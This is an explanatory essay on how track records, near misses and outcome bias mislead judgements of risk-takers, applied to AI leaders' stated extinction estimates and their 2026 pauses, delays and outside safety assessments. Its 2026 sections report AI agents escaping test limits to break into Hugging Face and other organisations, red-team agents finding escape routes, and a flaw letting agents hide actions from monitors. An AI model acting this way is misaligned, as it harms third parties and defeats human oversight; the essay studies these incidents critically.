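A leader's record might still reassure people by showing that the gambles were safer than they looked, but only if the record were very long. Someone who faces a 26% chance of ruin in each gamble has about a 5% chance of surviving ten in a row. By the usual 95% standard, ten gambles without ruin are compatible with a ruin chance of up to 26% each.

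| Gambles survived | Highest ruin chance per gamble that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 62 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These are upper limits, so a person with ten successful gambles may have been very careful. But it would take 62 successes to show that the risk was below the 4.8% threshold, and no founder has staked everything that many times.

The record is even less informative if observers meet only survivors. Suppose 1,000 people each take ten gambles. About 904 survive all ten if each gamble carries a 1% chance of ruin, and about 49 do if the chance is 26%. An interviewer who talks only to survivors will hear about ten successes out of ten in both cases, so their records carry no information about the chance of ruin. To estimate it, the interviewer needs to know how many people started.

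We can learn more from survivors' records when people differ in how much risk they take. If half of the thousand face a 1% chance of ruin and half face 26%, about 95% of the survivors come from the careful half, so a survivor picked at random is probably careful. The richest survivors may not be, since they were all gamblers in the earlier thousand-person example.

Humanity's record raises a similar problem, because nobody would be left to look back on human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that this hides part of the evidence about extinction risks, and called the effect an anthropic shadow. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that it is a reason to think the risks are higher.

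A business record is also evidence about the wrong kind of risk. A company that has come close to bankruptcy ten times has learned something about bankruptcy, but it may never have risked a catastrophe beyond the company itself.

### What people learn from a narrow escape

Close calls can add information that a list of successes and failures leaves out. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that a space programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one that had a single unusual failure. Suppose one programme flies 20 missions without a loss, but eight of them run into trouble that destroys the spacecraft one time in five, so the risk of loss is 8% per flight. Another programme loses one spacecraft in 20 flights and has no close calls, which suggests a risk of about 5%. The first programme is more dangerous, but it looks safer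 to anyone who counts only losses.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam debris struck it during launch. Foam had hit the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Seven harmless strikes are compatible with a disaster risk of up to 35% per strike, so the unbroken record was weak evidence that foam strikes were safe.

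People often give a manager who escapes failure by luck as much credit as one who succeeds. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. The lucky and successful managers got similar ratings, and both were rated significantly higher than managers whose mission failed. An organisation that promotes managers on such ratings will reward some people whose decisions nearly ended in disaster.

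In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon's *Close encounters* explains that a near miss seems to change how people perceive the danger or its consequences, more than how likely they think it is. In the formula, L feels smaller while p stays the same. A leader could therefore become bolder after a narrow escape without changing their estimate of the probability of failure.

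A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that only the tree saved it.

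How people interpret a near miss depends on their personality as well as the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* developed a ten-question scale from the answers of 298 people and used it to predict how individuals would respond to a near-miss scenario. The scale measured something other than a general willingness to take risks. A board could therefore appoint someone who is no more willing than most to take risks but is too easily reassured by narrow escapes.

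Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews research on farmers. In some of the studies, a close call made people more cautious, while in others it gave them a greater sense of control. Any increase in caution may fade with time.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides a larger test, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Commercial aviation is unusually good at learning from mistakes, so newer industries may well do worse.

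Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, so organisations often have a chance to learn from them beforehand. It does not follow that most near misses lead to disaster, because investigators search the past much more thoroughly after a crash than after a safe landing. BYU News describes a study of two decades of unmanned NASA missions, in which NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. A leader's priorities can therefore affect which warnings reach senior managers, whatever the leader's appetite for risk.

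### Does boldness with money carry over to danger?

A founder's willingness to bet a fortune does not necessarily show how he would treat a danger to life, because people do not have one general appetite for risk. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz (2002) asked people about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, and found that someone who takes risks in one area may avoid them in another. Yaniv Hanoch, Joseph Johnson and Andreas Wilke (2006) recruited people known for taking a particular kind of risk, and found that bungee jumpers, for example, could be quite ordinary in their attitude to financial risk.

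Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found a stronger link in a survey of about 22,000 Germans. People who said they took risks in one part of life tended to say they took risks in other parts too, with typical correlations of around 0.5. This suggests some general appetite for risk, although people who like to think of themselves as bold may exaggerate in every answer. A correlation of 0.5 also means that attitudes in one area explain only a quarter of the variance in another.

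The link may also hold among executives. Matthew Cain and Stephen McKeon (2016) found that chief executives with a private pilot's licence ran companies that borrowed more, made more acquisitions and had more volatile share prices. But most people with a pilot's licence are wealthy and confident, and wealth or confidence could also affect how they run a company.

When people are selected for extreme boldness in one area, even a weak correlation with boldness in another can be noticeable. If the correlation between financial risk-taking and risk-taking in another area is 0.5, a founder two standard deviations above average in the first would on average be one standard deviation above in the second. With a correlation of 0.2, the founder would on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above, hardly different from average. None of these studies measured willingness to impose a risk of death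 on billions of people, so they don't show which correlation is closer to the true one for AI.

### What AI leaders say about the danger

Several AI leaders have said publicly how dangerous they think the technology is. If the simple formula applies, anyone who goes ahead despite a risk p must think the loss is less than (1 − p) / p times the gain. The last column of the table gives this limit for their estimates.

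| Person | Public statement | Largest loss, compared with the gain, that would justify going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 9 to 3 times |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity (2024) | 9 to 4 times |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | 19 times to equal |
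| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The risk is not zero, but he gives no figure | |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015); he did not expect extinction (2023) | |

Amodei is going ahead even though his estimate is well above the 4.8% threshold. He might value success very highly, or think that others would build the technology less safely. He may also have meant disasters far short of extinction, which would make L smaller. *If Anyone Builds It* compares his estimate with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The comparison shows how extreme the estimate is, but bridge engineers have less reason to accept a high risk, because a town can usually do without a new bridge and no rival will build a less safe one in its place.

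If Anyone Builds It also argues that these estimates may be far too low. It compares them to a first-time contractor's assurance that a huge project has only a 20% chance of running into trouble. Even a leader who puts the risk at 25% could be overoptimistic. The book suggests that some leaders do not fully believe what they say about extinction. Someone may say 20% in an interview but act as if the risk were 2%, so a published estimate is not a reliable measure of the p in the formula.

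### What they did in 2026

The events of 2026 gave AI leaders several chances to act on their stated fears.

| Date | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
| 12 September | Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace AI development | Altman and Musk supported him publicly |
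| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | News reports said that GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI shelved its planned October release |
| 30 November | Anthropic reported no new incident | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

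The Hugging Face attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* explains that the models were not supposed to have internet access and that some of their tasks were deliberately impossible. The models found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, got online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

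In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring of its most capable models, which it estimates requires about 20% more computing power than those models use by themselves. It also said that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A leader who simply took comfort from a narrow escape would have had little reason to accept the extra computing or the competitive harm.

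But the Hugging Face attack was a near miss with obvious danger, the kind that led airlines to improve. It had a real victim, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have treated it as a success. All three of OpenAI's decisions in the table followed an incident or a bad test result, so they are better evidence that the company reacts to warnings than that it looks for danger in advance.

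During the September pause, OpenAI looked for danger by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found ways to reach the internet and move between systems. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the exercise also provided evidence that its existing protections worked, because the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet unnoticed. That may well be true, but people also talk this way when they see a near miss as proof of strength.

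Weaknesses that have not yet caused harm are a harder test of how a company handles risk. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

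### Was Anthropic's delay caution?

Anthropic's delay of model training in November looks more like caution taken in advance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed training until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

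Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Its November decision may have been partly a response to those incidents, even if it was also proactive. Anthropic kept some research going through smaller experiments, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay.

A six-week delay is also weak evidence of a leader's appetite for risk, because almost anyone who believed Amodei's estimates would accept it if they thought the extra security work would help even slightly. Suppose the risk is 10%, L is twenty times B, and the delay reduces the gain by 1%. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A much bolder leader, for whom L is only three times B, would need a reduction of about 0.23 points.

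Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the shares and a major stock index added the company on the same day, so the delay may not have caused the rise. But the rise makes it hard to argue that shareholders punished Anthropic for being careful.

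Some observers suspect commercial motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower development would suit the AI companies because each new model costs much more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture, which usually happens slowly and out of public view. A company can profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, so the danger could be real even if the motive is commercial.

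Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, also put pressure on the industry from inside when he resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. But the talk of slowing down unsettled some of the companies' customers, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for training AI models, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Cheng (2026) noted in September, in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, that other forces were still pushing companies to speed up.

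Amodei's legal proposals fit the idea that competition limits how cautious a company will be on its own. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days at first, four to six times as long. A leader who was worried about the danger but unwilling to fall behind would also favor a longer wait in law than the one his company had adopted on its own. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Such an agreement might be illegal, because competition law could treat it as a cartel.

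In their own essay, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligent AI could exceed human abilities. Companies could raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards worked. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than human control. Taken literally, this would make L so large that almost no gain could justify a serious risk. But the essay does not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits, so OpenAI has given up little by making the promise.

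Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its security progress by January. An extension would cost more, and outsiders would learn more about his priorities from it, especially if competitors kept training. UA.News cites Yahoo Finance's view that the effects of a longer delay could appear in the second half of 2027.

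## What could stop organisations from promoting people for luck?

A board can keep luck out of its judgement by assessing a decision before anyone knows the result. When it approves an acquisition, for instance, it can record how good the chief executive's reasons were and how much credit the decision deserves. The principals in Tilburg who had to set the bonus in advance couldn't reward luck. But people rarely choose to restrict themselves this way, as Brownback and Kuhn found with their die, so an organisation probably needs a rule that requires it.

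Such a rule discards some evidence, because a board that doesn't know everything the executive knew can learn a little from the result. The board could instead write its verdict before it sees the result, then adjust it slightly once it knows the result.

### Writing down the odds

A written estimate of the odds stops people from misremembering them later. It can also show why someone gambles. Suppose two executives each approve 20 projects, and six of each executive's projects succeed. A board that saw only these results could not tell the two executives apart. But suppose one had written down a 30% chance of success for every project, and the other 70%. If 70% had been right, the chance of six or fewer successes would have been less than one in 3,000, so the second executive is overoptimistic. The first knew the odds and accepted them, which may have been sensible if the successes paid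 enough.

Executives who know that the board will check their estimates may write down low odds so that they can beat them. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, removes this incentive by charging the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

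Saying 50% or 90% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25.

Records of this kind need many decisions to be informative. A chief executive may make only three enormous bets in a career, and if one given a 70% chance of success fails, that is almost no evidence about the executive's judgement. For rare disasters, there may be no results to check. When there are few decisions to judge, reviewing the reasoning behind successes can help. *The fair reward problem* repeats advice from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner to hold post-mortems on successes too, because a success can come from two errors that happened to cancel out.

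### Comparing people side by side

Outcome bias might shrink when judges can directly compare a lucky person who had bad motives with an unlucky person who had good ones. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested this in five experiments. Participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions had led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together.

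Comparing people made outcome bias worse, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants who saw both individuals gave more weight to outcomes when rewarding and punishing them and when judging how valuable it would be to deal with them again. Comparison had the same effect when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes reduced the bias among participants who were comparing. Sezer and colleagues infer that comparison had made intentions harder to attend to. A hiring committee could apply the finding by reading each candidate's reasons for a decision before seeing any results, although the experiments contrasted fair and selfish motives, not prudent and reckless bets.

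Francesca Gino, one of the four researchers, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her three co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in her published work, that she had not helped collect the data for any of these five experiments.

Judging candidates one at a time can encourage stereotyping. Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that evaluators relied more on group stereotypes when they assessed people separately, and more on individual performance when they assessed them together. Assessing candidates together therefore helps able people from groups that employers underrate, but it also helps lucky people if the performance was partly luck.

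### Waiting longer and adjusting for risk

*The fair reward problem* describes three ways of measuring merit. An organisation can look at the raw outcome at a single moment, adjust that outcome for the risk taken along the way, or judge how well a person or system would cope with conditions that have not yet occurred.

The paper uses a simple model to show how long an organisation must wait before raw outcomes become informative. If skill adds μ to a person's result each year and luck varies it by σ, then after T years skill has contributed μT, while luck has typically contributed σ√T. The two are equal at

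T* = (σ / μ)².

For an investor with an average return of 5% a year and a yearly variation of 20%, T* is 16 years. After four years, skill has added 20 percentage points, but luck has typically added or removed 40. Waiting four times as long only halves the effect of luck relative to that of skill.

Delaying a bonus for several years therefore helps, but slowly. Many chief executives leave before T*, and a bonus that depends on later results also depends on what their successors do, so they may gain or lose from someone else's luck.

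When an organisation has to decide sooner, *The fair reward problem* suggests rewarding people in the middle of the ranking. In one of its simulated populations, people in the third to fifth tenths from the top had the best ratio of skill to volatility for about the first year, and then the top tenth overtook them. This ratio favours steady people, whom venture investors don't always want.

Chengwei Liu, who built the model of early luck with Jerker Denrell, also recommends learning from the second best. In Imperial Business School's *What business leaders can learn from challenging the notions of luck*, he describes following 50 companies that famous management books had praised. Within five years of the books' publication, 16 had failed and 23 were underperforming. Regression to the mean would cause some decline even if the companies were excellent, and the figures don't show that second-tier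 companies did better. If second place paid the most, a salesperson close to first place in December could also earn more by selling less.

Measuring risk directly avoids that problem. In the simulations, dividing each person's average growth by its volatility picked out people with more skill and less exposure to luck, even with only two observations per person. But this works badly when the danger is rare and severe. Someone who earns a steady 5% a year with a 2% yearly chance of ruin has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without being ruined, and their smooth record would earn an excellent score.

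Nuclear engineers can partly correct for luck by using detailed models of each plant to calculate how likely an incident was to become a serious accident. If a plant has had ten incidents, each with a 5% chance of damaging the reactor core, there was about a 40% chance that at least one would do so, and its managers should not get full credit if none did. *The fair reward problem* discusses whether Fukushima Daini was better than its neighbour, Fukushima Daiichi, or partly luckier, since Daini happened to keep an external power line after the 2011 tsunami. Calculating these odds requires an accurate model of how a system fails, which is much harder to build for a new technology than for a reactor.

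### A lottery among the best three

In the early eighteenth century, the University of Basel began choosing its professors partly by lot. Powerful families had been interfering in appointments, and a law of 1718 was meant to stop them. If two or three candidates qualified, the university drew lots between them. If more than three qualified, the professors were split at random into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and the university drew lots between the three nominees.

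Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested a version of this method on 864 students in Zurich. The students, in 144 groups of six, answered general-knowledge questions, such as naming the capital of Vietnam, under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery picked the leader from the top three scorers, and in the rest it picked from all six members. Participants knew which method their group used.

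The researchers define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people, so they measured both overconfidence and abuse. Leaders counted as overconfident if they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. To measure abuse, the researchers then had each leader choose one of four ways to divide money, in units worth about 11 US cents.

| Choice | Leader receives | Each of the other five receives | Group total |
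|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

A selfish leader took a larger share and reduced the total. The next table shows how many leaders made either selfish choice. The last two columns follow from the researchers' statistical results.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
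|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate that a strongly overconfident leader had a 42.3% chance of choosing selfishly after winning the contest outright, and a 10.2% chance when chosen by lottery from the top three. They argue that winning a contest confirms overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional, while a lottery reminds them that they were lucky. The difference doesn't seem to come from a shared view that winners deserve more, because only 7% of other students surveyed thought a selfish division was appropriate for a leader who had come top.

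But the overall number of selfish leaders hardly changed. Under the lottery among the top three, overconfident leaders behaved less selfishly and the rest more selfishly. Berger and colleagues call the increase among the rest inconclusive and leave it to future research, since their theory concerns only the overconfident. An organisation would find it harder to ignore, because it often doesn't know whether the person it is appointing is overconfident.

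The experiment is weak evidence about chief executives. It lasted 45 minutes, and each leader made one risk-free decision about sharing money. A leader who shares generously might still borrow too much or underestimate a danger. Chief executives have usually won many earlier contests, so a final lottery may do little to change what they think of themselves. However, the researchers suggest that a lottery might have a larger effect on executives, who tend to be more narcissistic than students. The researchers also could not test whether competitions select more overconfident people, the part of the problem most relevant to the argument about AI leaders.

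Liu also favours choosing chief executives at random from a qualified pool, but he worries that staff may lose confidence in a leader chosen this way. According to Warwick Business School, he suggests keeping the lottery secret. Berger and colleagues' explanation is that leaders become less hubristic because they know they were lucky, so the board would still have to tell the new chief executive and trust them to keep quiet.

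Lotteries discard information about skill. In the experiment, top scorers answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, but leaders drawn from the top three answered only about 3.5 more. Less is lost when the finalists are similar in skill because earlier rounds have already removed the weaker candidates, as in the sales example. Some research funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, already allocate some of their grants by lot.

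### When a failure reaches everyone

A society may not want boards to screen out every gambler. Suppose 100 founders each stake 1 unit on a different idea, with a 5% chance of getting back 40. Each unit returns 2 on average, and the chance that all 100 fail is only 0.6%. Most founders lose their stake, but other people can use the inventions of the few who succeed. Promoting only steady people would give up these gains, and the earlier studies linking overconfident chief executives to more patents suggest the loss could be real.

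This argument depends on each failure staying separate from the others. If every venture also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys what all 100 founders have built, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 37%. Adding more ventures then makes total ruin more likely, rather than less likely as it did when failures were separate, and one founder's success cannot make up for another's disaster. People who never agreed to the gamble also lose. A society can therefore tolerate bold founders of software companies or restaurants and still demand much stricter checks on a technology that could harm everyone.

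Those checks have to examine procedure, because checking results would come too late to prevent a disaster. But a review of procedure can reward good paperwork. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are dangerous, and a careful reviewer approves 90% of the safe projects and 20% of the dangerous ones. About 5% of the approved projects will be dangerous. If a reviewer sees only well-written documents and approves 80% of the dangerous projects and still 90% of the safe ones, the figure rises to about 18%, close to the 20% expected with no review. Reviewers therefore need enough access to check what the documents claim.

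### Checks on AI companies in 2026

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one before continuing to train an AI forces a company to defend that decision before it knows the outcome. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its outside assessments complement its own safety cases. A company has a reason to find its own argument convincing, so the value of a safety case depends largely on whether outsiders can test it.

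Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model.

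Anthropic has come closest to this. It has given six people from METR laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval before they publish.

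Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR's power comes mainly from what it publishes.

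OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any restrictions limited its work.

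Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work may make models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence about OpenAI's decisions.

The table shows how far each check had got by December 2026.

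| Check | What it covers | Legal force | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | The company's own argument that its work is safe enough | Voluntary | OpenAI refers to them alongside its outside assessments |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and safety practices | Voluntary | Access began by mid-October |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Training, tests and monitoring | Voluntary, under signed agreements | Announced in November |
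| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators | Not legally enforceable | OpenAI counts its assessments towards it |
| California's frontier AI law | Published safety plans and incident reports | Binding | In force since January |

As passed in 2025, the California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. Signatories of the White House Accord went further by pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But the accord sets no legal penalty for breaking the pledge.

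California can also act through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These allegations are not findings. Courts can impose binding orders, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

Outside review had already taken place at Anthropic, where METR had reviewed several risk reports before it got wider access. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had completed their pilot review, but the new assessments had barely begun. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week project, which could not have finished before late December even if it had started that day. Apollo's four-month assessment would run until at least mid-March 2027.
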